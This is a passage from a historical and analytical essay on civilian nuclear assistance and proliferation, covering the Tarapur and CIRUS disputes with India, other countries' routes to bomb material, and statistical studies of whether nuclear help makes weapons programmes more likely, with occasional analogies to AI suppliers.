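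Those terms were strict for a country so good at playing suppliers off against each other. India could find several sellers of reactors, but enriched uranium was much harder to get. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Parliament of India (1978) that India did not produce any, and that Tarapur was the only Indian power station that needed it because the others had different designs. The United States could therefore put one station at risk, but not India's whole nuclear programme.

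Fuel deliveries slowed after 1975, when the United States changed its procedures. Desai told the Parliament of India that a shipment of 7.6 tonnes, due in September 1977, was held up while Congress considered the new law. Carter visited India in January 1978 and promised its parliament that the fuel would come. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issued the export licences, then put off its decision.

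Carter hoped that Desai would accept full-scope safeguards. Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, calls the visit a public relations victory that achieved little of substance. India kept its other facilities closed to inspectors, and Carter made exceptions so that fuel shipments could continue. India had applied for two more shipments of about 19 tonnes each before a deadline in September 1979. Carter authorised both on 19 June 1980, along with spare parts, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. He told Congress that refusing would be "seriously prejudicial to the achievement of United States non-proliferation objectives". Congress could block the export only if both chambers voted against it, and that did not happen.

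Carter's reasoning makes sense because India also had leverage. The used fuel at Tarapur contained plutonium and was still in India. India held that if the United States broke the contract, India would be free to end safeguards on that fuel, reprocess it and use the plutonium as it liked. A cut-off meant to extend inspections to the rest of India's programme could therefore have ended them at Tarapur, the one station where the United States had secured them. A customer using an AI model on the supplier's computers would hold nothing comparable to the used fuel, except what it had learned or copied from the model's answers.

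India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament, that in July 1982 the United States had proposed that France take over the fuel deliveries. French fuel arrived in May 1983. The arrangement let the United States stop supplying India without giving India grounds to end the safeguards, though India still did not accept the condition that had caused the dispute.

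Spare parts were harder to replace. Business India (1993) reported that an American embargo had forced the operators to reduce each reactor from 210 to 160 megawatts. Losing nearly a quarter of the station's capacity was expensive for India but did not make it change its policy.

Some Americans thought their government was giving up its leverage too easily. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief from an American nonproliferation group, disputed India's claim that it could use Tarapur's plutonium for any purpose after 1993. It urged the United States to suspend the French fuel deliveries until India withdrew the claim, and to demand early repayment of development loans if that failed. The group wanted the United States to act before the last fuel arrived in 1993, because after that it would have no more deliveries to withhold.

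France ended its supply that year, when the original agreement expired. Some Indian atomic energy officials suspected that this was a ploy to make India sign the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). By then the suppliers had agreed to require full-scope safeguards, so India could no longer avoid the American condition by buying from another member of the group.

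India held out for 28 years after the 1978 act, and in the end the United States changed its position. A law of December 2006 let the president exempt an agreement with India from several requirements of American nuclear export law, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains.

### Brazil's order from West Germany

The dispute over Tarapur involved a country that had tested a nuclear device, but the United States also worried customers that had not. In July 1974, two months after India's test, the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium. Sarkar describes this as a commercial decision, taken with little thought for how allies would react. West European countries and Japan, which ran reactors on American enriched uranium, began to doubt that the United States was a reliable supplier.

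Eleven months later, Brazil signed what people called the "deal of the century" with West Germany. The West German company Kraftwerk Union was to supply at least eight reactors, along with plants for every stage of the fuel cycle, including enrichment by a method that forces uranium gas through curved nozzles. The contract was worth 10 to 12 billion marks and was West Germany's largest export order until then.

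The timing suggests that Brazil wanted to secure its own fuel supply, but an enrichment plant would also have suited a country that wanted the option of making a bomb. Brazil had a military government and had not signed the NPT, and American officials suspected its intentions. It agreed to IAEA safeguards on the deal, but this does not establish why it wanted the plant.

The evidence is clearer on how the American suspension affected rival suppliers than on how it affected Brazil's plans. Sarkar argues that the suspension gave West Germany and France another reason to develop their own fuel-cycle technology and sell it abroad. West German companies already needed foreign orders because demand at home was falling and protesters were occupying reactor sites. The suspension therefore probably helped to create a competitor.

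Carter's government later tried repeatedly to get West Germany to cancel the contract, without success. Sarkar explains that the United States had less to offer West Germany than it had to offer France, and that West Germany treated nuclear exports much like any others.

Other countries had wanted independence from foreign suppliers well before 1974. France had started a pilot enrichment plant by 1958, and Romania turned down Soviet fuel in the 1960s although nobody had cut off its supply. South Korea's interest in reprocessing began with doubts about American military protection. Supply cut-offs were only one reason countries sought their own plants, and often not the main one.

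### When to use the threat

Threatening to cut off a country gives a supplier more leverage than doing it, because a country that has been cut off has nothing more to lose from that supplier and a strong reason to replace what is missing. South Korea gave in while it could still expect American finance and Canadian reactors, and before it had received the plant that worried the United States. China had already received much of what it needed when the Soviet Union stopped helping.

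Yet threats also lose their force if a supplier never carries them out. When Carter kept sending fuel to India, West German officials complained of a double standard, since the United States was asking them to give up sales to the same country. Suppliers are also reluctant to punish friends, because a cut-off damages the relationship. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, argues that governments provide nuclear help largely to strengthen alliances and other useful relationships.

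Applying new conditions only to new contracts would avoid some of this trouble, and France insisted on it in 1975. But old contracts can run for decades. Tarapur's terms were set in 1963, before anyone had used plutonium from a civilian reactor in a nuclear explosion, and they had 15 years left when Congress changed the law.

Russia has more recently tried to keep control by owning the plants it builds abroad. Under the "build-own-operate" model it introduced in 2010, it controls a power station from construction and fuelling to waste disposal and dismantling. Turkey, the first country to lease American uranium, has signed such a contract with Russia. The United States has meanwhile asked some customers to promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

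Gheorghe doubted in 2019 that either approach would survive competition among the United States, Russia and China. Saudi Arabia had bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and also wanted power reactors and enrichment technology. She wrote that Saudi Arabia could turn to China for easier terms if the United States and Russia insisted on strict ones, and that those two countries might then relax theirs.

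## How civilian nuclear help reached weapons programmes

Suppliers began to worry about easy terms largely because of a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. Canada provided the reactor, the United States sold India the heavy water to run it, and India used plutonium from it in its nuclear explosion of May 1974. This is the clearest case of civilian help leading to a bomb. People often blame Atoms for Peace for other countries' weapons programmes too, including some that relied on a French reactor or stolen European designs.

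Civilian help has reached weapons programmes by four routes. The simplest is to take supplied material, such as the highly enriched fuel of a research reactor, and use it in a bomb. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to do this with fuel from its French and Soviet research reactors. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel.

A supplied facility is harder to control than supplied material because it makes new material. A reactor produces plutonium and can keep doing so for decades with fuel from other sources.

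Trained people and published designs are another route. Engineers who have worked on an inspected plant can build a second one at home that inspectors have no right to enter. Finally, a civilian programme provides cover by giving a government an innocent reason to hire chemists, buy equipment and separate plutonium. It also lets the government put off deciding whether it wants a bomb. India used all four routes to some extent, though the main material it imported for CIRUS was heavy water, which cannot itself explode.

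### CIRUS and its heavy water

Canada gave India the CIRUS reactor as foreign aid, under the Colombo Plan for development in Asia. In the agreement of 28 April 1956, summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada agreed to pay the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor, supervise its installation, train staff and send experts. India agreed to provide the site, local labour and materials, and to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

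CIRUS followed the design of Canada's NRX research reactor and produced 40 megawatts of heat. It ran on natural uranium, so India did not need anyone to enrich its fuel. India began making uranium metal at Trombay in 1959, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, and CIRUS started up the following year.

The reactor also needed heavy water, which India could not yet make. In February 1955 the AEC agreed to sell some, even though India had not signed an agreement for cooperation. Accounts of the amount range from 10 to 30 tons. The Arms Control Association's figure of 10 covers only the first part of the sale. According to the AEC's minutes, the commissioners approved another 11 short tons in 1956. The total was therefore 21 short tons, or 19 tonnes, which matches the American export records for CIRUS in 1960 cited in Foreign Policy (1986). At the price in the minutes,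 $28 a pound, the whole amount would have cost nearly $1.2 million.

In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, the physicist who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, told Gerard Smith of the State Department that effective international controls were essential. Without them, he warned, "even a country like India" would "go into the weapons business" once it was producing plutonium.

Few American officials seem to have shared his concern. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, had asked the United States for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions, and Washington had refused. But according to the Arms Control Association, American officials never suspected him of trying to produce nuclear weapons. They were more worried about India moving closer to the Soviet Union and China, and they offered the heavy water years before the reactor was ready for it.

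### A promise without inspectors

India could use the American heavy water only in its research reactor programme and could not pass it on, according to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1956). The final contract, which India and the United States signed on 16 March 1960, limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The contract did not define "peaceful", and the United States had no inspectors at CIRUS.

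Canada had little more control. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) lists the terms that Canada sent Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru in February 1960, which a Canadian diplomat showed to an American official that April. India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together.

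The audit would cover only plutonium made in the 100 or fewer fuel elements that Canada was supplying. India also planned to use its own fuel in the reactor, and the two governments accepted that they could not tell which elements a given quantity of plutonium had come from. India could instead offer Canada an equivalent amount at a fair market price. Canada therefore had no claim to plutonium made from Indian uranium, even though it had supplied the reactor.

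The American official told Williamson that in his view Canada had no safeguards at all. He asked how Canada could defend inspection so firmly at the IAEA while giving it up in a deal with India. Williamson replied, off the record, that he personally disagreed with the terms. The president of Canada's state reactor company had negotiated the original agreement directly with Bhabha, and the foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. Both governments now wanted to keep the terms quiet.

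Three days later Williamson offered a better defence. Canada had signed the original agreement in 1956, before safeguards had become a priority, and could not add them to the supplementary one. If Canada refused to settle, India might finish the reactor alone and load it entirely with Indian fuel. Canada feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canada's reputation. It had staked too much prestige on CIRUS to withdraw, so it had lost most of its bargaining power before the reactor started.

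### How much plutonium CIRUS made

India has never published how much plutonium the CIRUS reactor produced. Ramana, a physicist who has spent decades estimating the amount, explains in *The Inaccessible Archive* (2022) that public figures for the reactor's power give only a maximum, because India keeps secret how often it shut down and for how long. In 2007 he and a colleague asked the Indian authorities for much less sensitive information, including the cost of transporting used fuel from a new reactor. Officials refused, citing the national interest.

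The maximum is easy to work out. A reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium per megawatt-day, meaning one megawatt of heat for one day, according to Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*. A full year at full power would therefore give:

40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.9 grams = 13,140 grams, or about 13 kilograms.

Rajaraman assumes that CIRUS ran at about 70 per cent of capacity for most of its life, which brings the figure down to 9 kilograms of plutonium a year. He assumes a weapon needs 5 kilograms, so the reactor would have made enough for a bomb every six or seven months. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* gives a lower estimate of 4 to 7 kilograms a year. Even at 4 kilograms a year, CIRUS would have produced more than 40 kilograms between 1963 and the end of 1973, enough for eight bombs.

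How long the fuel stays in the reactor also matters. Over time, plutonium in the fuel absorbs more neutrons and forms heavier isotopes, which make a bomb harder to design. A government that wants good bomb material therefore takes the fuel out early, whereas power companies leave it in for as long as they can to save money. According to the International Business Times, a 1964 State Department report noted that India was changing the fuel in CIRUS as often as every six months and concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose. A research reactor may need new fuel for other reasons, so the frequent changes did not prove that India had decided to develop weapons.

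### The plant next door

India needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and it opened one at Trombay in 1964. No foreign government had the right to inspect it. The engineering designs came from Vitro International, an American company whose parent had helped to build such plants for the US weapons programme, though India described the plant as its own work. Bhabha signed the contract with Vitro in 1959, when the sale was legal and caused little concern. By then the AEC was itself sharing reprocessing methods with friendly countries.

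The plant was larger than CIRUS required. Rajaraman puts its original capacity at 30 tonnes of fuel a year, while CIRUS, running at 70 per cent of capacity, would have discharged about 10 tonnes.

American officials understood how little a country needed to buy from abroad. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Atoms for Peace was dangerous mainly because it spread knowledge of reactors and plutonium separation, and less because of the material the United States gave away. Any reasonably industrial country could learn from open publications how to build a plant that separated 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, for about half a million dollars. A reactor to supply it would cost $10 million to $15 million. The knowledge was therefore hard to withhold, but the CIRUS reactor saved India the largest expense.

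India also sent scientists to study at American nuclear laboratories, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*. How much this contributed is hard to measure. Distillations quotes Homi Sethna, who oversaw construction of the reprocessing plant and later ran the Indian Atomic Energy Commission, as calling the initial cooperation agreement "the bedrock on which our nuclear program has been built". Yet Sethna had studied chemical engineering at the University of Michigan in the 1940s, before Atoms for Peace existed, and Raja Ramanna, who led the work on the 1974 device, had earned his doctorate in London. India would have had some capable nuclear scientists anyway, though probably fewer and with less experience.

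Historians disagree about whether India wanted a bomb from the beginning. Weiss, in *India and the NPT*, has no doubt that Bhabha was interested in one from the start. Joseph Cirincione, a nonproliferation specialist cited by the Federation of American Scientists, saw little evidence of Indian interest in weapons during the 1950s.

The plutonium plant fits either view. Bhabha had a civilian reason for building it, because he planned to use plutonium in breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume and would eventually let India use its large thorium deposits. *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* records a conversation in which R. K. Nehru, a senior Indian diplomat and a relative of the prime minister, gave a military reason. He said that Jawaharlal Nehru had never ruled out nuclear weapons for all time, and that the prime minister's approval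 of the plant was evidence of this. He added that the process had some industrial uses but mattered mainly because India could use it for military production if necessary.

India later put about 22 kilograms of Trombay's plutonium into Purnima, a small test reactor that also helped Indian physicists understand how a bomb would behave. The device India tested in 1974 used at most about 8 kilograms.

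### An explosion that India called peaceful

Canada and the United States both foresaw that India might set off a nuclear explosion, and both warned against it. Canadian officials learned in 1968 that India might be working on a nuclear device. In September 1970 the State Department (1970) told its embassy in New Delhi that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon. The department would therefore regard using CIRUS plutonium in an explosive, whatever its purpose, as a breach of the heavy-water contract.

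The United States formally told India this on 16 November. According to Firstpost, Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. After India stopped releasing its production statistics, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned it not to use plutonium of Canadian origin in a nuclear device.

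In February 1972, State Department analysts anticipated India's justification for a nuclear test, writing that it would probably describe the test as peaceful and therefore consistent with its agreements, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). That August, American intelligence agencies put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". On 7 September, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi visited Trombay and told the scientists to build the device, as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts.

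India set off a nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The Nixon administration had treated India's nuclear programme as a low priority, and the test took American intelligence by surprise. That day the State Department cabled its London embassy about India's promises. Schneider (1974) wrote in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* that if the plutonium had come from the CIRUS reactor, the United States had a problem with India, which did not share its interpretation of the contract. Schneider also reviewed Indian leaders' statements about their nuclear plans and found that they had not lied.

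India's legal position was stronger than it may look. In 1957 the United States had started a programme, Plowshare, to develop nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging harbours and canals, so American officials had treated some explosions as peaceful. Washington did not tell India that peaceful use excluded such explosions until ten years after signing the contract. By then the NPT had closed this gap by banning "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, but India had not joined. A supplier of AI that banned "harmful" use without defining it would invite the same argument.

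"Peaceful" is a much less convincing description of what India built. In 1997 Ramanna told an Indian news agency that "an explosion is an explosion" and that the test at Pokhran "was a bomb".

Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India. The United States moved more slowly because it also wanted assurances about the fuel at Tarapur. In August 1974 an official argued in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* that the government had to raise the issue of the heavy water with India, but he wanted to wait until the Tarapur talks had finished. His reason for raising it was that other countries that might want a bomb were watching.

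Three decades later, the United States still had not decided whether India had broken the contract. Robert Joseph, a State Department official, told a Senate committee that a "conclusive answer was not possible", according to the Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*. He said CIRUS had also contained heavy water from India and a third country.

The figures in Foreign Policy make this hard to accept. The reactor's design allowed for losses of only 0.3 per cent of its heavy water a year, so by 1974 India would have needed to replace about 4 per cent of the American supply. India made no heavy water of its own until 1962. Unless it had deliberately drained and refilled the reactor, nearly all the water in CIRUS was still American. But by the time Joseph spoke, the United States was negotiating a new nuclear agreement with India and had little reason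 to find India guilty.

Inspection might not have caught the diversion anyway. Schneider cited a Canadian opinion from 1972 that India could easily take enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. After the test, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive, Canadian inspectors privately told American diplomats that the Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan had probably added to India's weapons-grade stock too. They had seen several fuel bundles removed after producing less than 600 megawatt-days per tonne, compared with Rajaraman's average of 7,000 for India's power reactors. New reactors often discharge some fuel early, so a few bundles were weak evidence. Although the inspectors had regular access to the site, they could only report what they saw.

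### Israel, Pakistan and Iran

The Arms Control Association says that Israel, India and Pakistan all diverted American nuclear assistance to military use. This is true of the heavy water supplied to India, but Israel and Pakistan received mostly training from the United States and got the decisive equipment from others. The United States also supplied Iran with a reactor, but Iran's enrichment programme came from a different source.

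| Country | From the United States | From others | Main route to bomb material |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Heavy water for CIRUS, training, a private company's reprocessing designs | CIRUS from Canada | Plutonium from CIRUS |
| Israel | Small research reactor, its fuel, training | Dimona reactor and reprocessing plant from France, heavy water from Norway | Plutonium from Dimona |
| Pakistan | Small research reactor, its fuel, training | Centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands, bomb design from China | Uranium enriched at Kahuta |
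| Iran | Tehran research reactor, its first fuel, training | Centrifuge designs and parts from the Khan network | Enriched uranium, with no known weapon |

Israel signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1955 and received a 5-megawatt research reactor, which began running at Nahal Soreq in 1960. Outside inspectors checked the reactor, and it could make very little plutonium. But in 1957 Israel secretly arranged for France to build a much larger heavy-water reactor near Dimona, with an underground plant for separating plutonium. Norway sold Israel the heavy water in return for a promise of peaceful use, and Argentina sold it uranium.

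American experts visited Dimona almost every year from 1961 to 1969, but Israel controlled what they saw and they never found the underground plant. The United States long suspected that Israel also obtained highly enriched uranium from a factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Investigators never proved it, and the factory was part of the domestic American industry, not Atoms for Peace. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

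Pakistan set out to build an arsenal with a Canadian reactor and scientists trained under Atoms for Peace, according to Distillations. The National Security Archive dates the decision by Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, to early 1972, just after the country lost a war with India. Distillations instead attributes the decision to officials' anger at India's 1974 test. The test probably made the programme more urgent.

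The Canadian reactor, Kanupp, was under IAEA safeguards, and nobody has shown that Pakistan took plutonium from it for weapons. Pakistan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan succeeded with uranium instead. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that made the parts. Pakistan then built its enrichment plant at Kahuta. China provided a bomb design and, by Khan's own account, enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons.

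American training did matter to Pakistan's programme. Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation to A. Q. Khan), who headed Pakistan's atomic energy commission from 1972, had attended the reactor school at Argonne. The United States kept giving Pakistan military aid for most of the 1980s, despite strong evidence of Pakistan's weapons work, because it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Washington failed to use its leverage over Pakistan, but that failure had little to do with civilian nuclear exports.

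The United States signed its agreement with Iran in 1957. Glick-Unterman's *Atomizing Iran* uses American archives to argue that the main aim was to keep Iran on the Western side. It also suggests that Eisenhower may have expected, or even welcomed, the spread of nuclear weapons as a deterrent. This suggestion rests partly on a sentence cut from a draft of the Atoms for Peace speech, about the danger to the free world if an enemy destroyed American production. That is weak evidence, since the sentence could just as well be an argument for protecting American factories.

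The United States supplied Tehran University with a 5-megawatt reactor and about 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to run it. The reactor started in 1967. Glick-Unterman dates it to 1959, but that is when the university founded its nuclear centre. From 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained Iranian students for master's degrees in nuclear engineering. The United States stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution. Argentina converted the reactor to use uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent and delivered a new load of fuel in 1993.

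Iran used the Tehran reactor for undeclared work. Between 1988 and 1993 its scientists irradiated uranium there and separated a tiny amount of plutonium, far too little for a weapon. The reactor had a larger consequence when its Argentine fuel ran low. In 2009 Iran and several other governments discussed exchanging Iranian low-enriched uranium for finished reactor fuel. The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent, saying that the reactor needed it. Enriching natural uranium to that level takes about nine-tenths of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium, and the reactor's real need for fuel gave Iran good cover for doing it.

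Iran's ability to enrich uranium came from centrifuge designs and parts that the Khan network sold it from 1987, not from Atoms for Peace. Iran built its main enrichment plant at Natanz in secret until an opposition group exposed the site in 2002. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much closer inspection. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched some uranium to 60 per cent.

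The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contained roughly 265 kilograms of U-235, about ten times the agency's threshold for one bomb. On 13 June Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The attacks mainly targeted plants that Iran had built with other countries' technology, not the American-supplied reactor in Tehran.

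The bombing damaged the plants but left inspectors knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A partial deal on inspections, reached in September, collapsed after the United Nations restored its sanctions. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to check the uranium since the attacks, so it could not confirm how much had survived or where it was.

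### Programmes that stopped

The Arms Control Association credits the ideas and institutions of Atoms for Peace with detecting and stopping diversion in Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil. The evidence is strongest for Taiwan.

Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor of the same type as CIRUS, and it started up in 1973. Taiwan had begun to plan for a bomb after China's first test in 1964, and its scientists were also building a reprocessing laboratory to separate plutonium. Unlike CIRUS, the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Inspections and American intelligence raised suspicions, and the United States pressed Taiwan, which promised in 1976 to stop all work on reprocessing. The following year the United States made it dismantle the laboratory.

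Taiwan tried again in the 1980s, after inspections had helped to uncover its first attempt. This time an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency exposed the work. He was Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, and he fled to the United States in January 1988. American officials then made Taiwan shut down the reactor for good, and most of its used fuel went to the United States.

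Taiwan gave in because it depended too heavily on the United States to refuse. Its nuclear power stations, which supplied about half its electricity in the mid-1980s, ran on enriched uranium from the United States, and it relied on American weapons to defend itself against China. India had the same kind of reactor but was much less dependent on the United States, which could at most threaten to cut off fuel for the Tarapur power station.

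South Korea depended on the United States in much the same way when it gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976. It had joined the NPT a year earlier, which put all its declared nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Still, in 1982 its scientists separated less than a gram of plutonium from uranium irradiated in an American-supplied research reactor, and in 2000 they used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent.

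South Korea reported these experiments in 2004, after its Additional Protocol took effect and obliged it to declare more of its research. The amounts were trivial, but the plutonium work did not become known for more than 20 years, even though it used a donated civilian reactor that inspectors already visited.

Argentina and Brazil are weaker examples, because both built enrichment plants in secret despite outside pressure. Argentina revealed its plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in November 1983, during the last weeks of its military government. Brazil's armed forces ran a hidden programme alongside the inspected one that West Germany was helping to build. The navy developed centrifuges, and the air force dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. German training probably helped the hidden programme, since engineers could move between the two programmes.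 Historians still disagree about whether either country had firmly decided to build a bomb.

Both countries changed course mainly for political reasons. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents wanted to end an expensive rivalry. In 1987 Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed José Sarney of Brazil around Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney told Alfonsín about Brazil's enrichment work before announcing it publicly. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, closed the shaft at Cachimbo.

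Export controls had probably helped by making the programmes slower and more expensive, but inspections came at the end. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Both countries also accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Neither had to give up enrichment, and Brazil still makes reactor fuel with centrifuges that its navy developed.

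## Whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely: the statistical evidence

India used civilian help to build a bomb, Taiwan and South Korea received similar help but gave up their weapons programs, and most recipients never tried to build one. These individual histories can't show whether civilian help makes weapons more likely on average. Since the 2000s, political scientists have tested this with data covering most countries over half a century. They still disagree, partly because they measure different kinds of help.

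### Agreements and weapons programmes

The broadest case against civilian help is Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements to examine which countries started weapons programmes and which built a bomb. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to do both, especially if they faced security threats. The link held even for training scientists or providing research reactors, which many suppliers consider harmless. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

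His explanation is that help lowers the cost of a weapons programme. A government that would never start one from nothing may be tempted if it already has a reactor and trained engineers and faces a dangerous neighbour. In a later book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons.

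Fuhrmann's measure is the closest to what the United States offered in the 1950s, which was mostly training, information and small reactors. But an agreement is only a rough sign of help. By February 1957 the United States had negotiated more than 40 agreements, while American companies had foreign orders for only 16 research reactors. His data also cover every supplier, so they cannot isolate the effect of American policy.

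### Who asks for help

The statistical evidence is hard to interpret mainly because governments that want weapons also have good reason to seek civilian nuclear help. Help and weapons programmes would then be correlated even if the help made no difference.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and 16 of them obtain civilian help, as do 24 of the other 80. A quarter of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme, whether or not they receive help, and no other country does. Four of the 40 countries with help would then start a programme, or 10 per cent, compared with one of the 60 without help, or under 2 per cent. Help would seem to make a weapons programme six times as likely, even though it had not changed any government's decision.

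This happened in Sweden, which created its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s explicitly to prepare for a weapons programme. Its interest in weapons therefore came before any reactor.

Suppliers also choose whom to help, which could bias the results in either direction. In a related study, Fuhrmann found that they favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also favour other democracies. An ally may have a superpower's protection and so less need for a bomb, which would make help look safer than it is. An enemy's enemy probably has a dangerous neighbour and so more need for one, which would make help look more harmful than it is.

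Researchers try to deal with this by comparing countries with similar wealth, rivalries and alliances, and by counting only help that came before the weapons programme. Neither method fully solves the problem, because nobody can measure how much a government privately wants a bomb, and a government may order a reactor years before it formally decides to build a bomb. Fuhrmann's finding that help matters most in threatened countries fits his explanation, but threatened countries are also the most likely to have sought help with a bomb in mind.

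The political scientist Philipp Bleek used a different statistical method, hazard models, which estimate how likely a country is to take a step in a given year if it has not yet done so. According to *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011), Bleek's models did not support Fuhrmann's claim, and in some of them countries with more civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that help could have held them back, and suspected that his models had left something out. Models that find a positive correlation may also have left something out.

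### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Matthew Kroenig makes a narrower claim in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), a response to Fuhrmann by four scholars. He studies "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, argues that this help gets a country past four obstacles by providing unpublished designs, reducing the need for trial and error, saving money, and shortening the time in which other governments can find out and intervene. A centrifuge, for example, has to spin at about 300 metres a second, and inexperienced engineers struggle to keep it from crashing. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried several methods of enriching uranium, including centrifuges and lasers, before settling on one that used electromagnets. When China gave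 Pakistan enrichment technology, by contrast, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

Kroenig found that countries receiving sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were countries above a certain level of industrial development. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and by his count three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. He does not count India, though its reprocessing plant used engineering designs from an American company. Including India would raise the total to four of nine, and decisions like this matter a great deal when there are so few cases.

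It makes little sense to ask whether help made these countries want weapons. Mao asked for a bomb before the Soviet Union offered him anything. Kroenig's results concern whether a country that already wants weapons can get them, so it is useful to compare these countries with ones that failed. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive help, but both refused, and it never built a bomb. Libya, however, obtained enrichment technology from the Khan network and still gave up its programme. Kroenig also cites a 2007 American estimate that Iran, another of the network's customers, might be able to produce weapons as early as 2009, but more than 15 years after that date Iran still had no known weapon.

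His evidence is also only loosely connected to Atoms for Peace. France gave sensitive help to Israel, the Soviet Union to China, and China to Pakistan, and each went well beyond anything Eisenhower had offered. The connection is closest for reprocessing, which suppliers once included in open civilian programmes, as the United States did when it advised on the plant at Mol.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving technical aid from the IAEA on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel, were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the agency, which had decided early on that countries could receive technical assistance without accepting safeguards. But countries propose the projects themselves, and one that asks for help with uranium chemistry rather than crops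 or cancer treatment may already be thinking about a bomb.

### Relative and absolute risk

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by Nicholas Miller, reaches a more reassuring conclusion. Miller counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction, so he leaves out research reactors, training and agreements that never led to construction. His data on weapons programmes come from the political scientist Christopher Way, who codes a country as pursuing weapons once it takes an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision to build a bomb.

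Miller lists 28 countries that had energy programmes and never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys. Seventeen countries pursued weapons after 1954. The energy programme came first in only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and of those five, only Argentina had a power reactor running when it began pursuing weapons. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan started building power reactors after they had begun working on weapons.

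He then calculated how often countries started a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000. The unit is the country-year, so one country observed for ten years counts as ten. Miller's percentages imply the numbers of starts in this table:

| Power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
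| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

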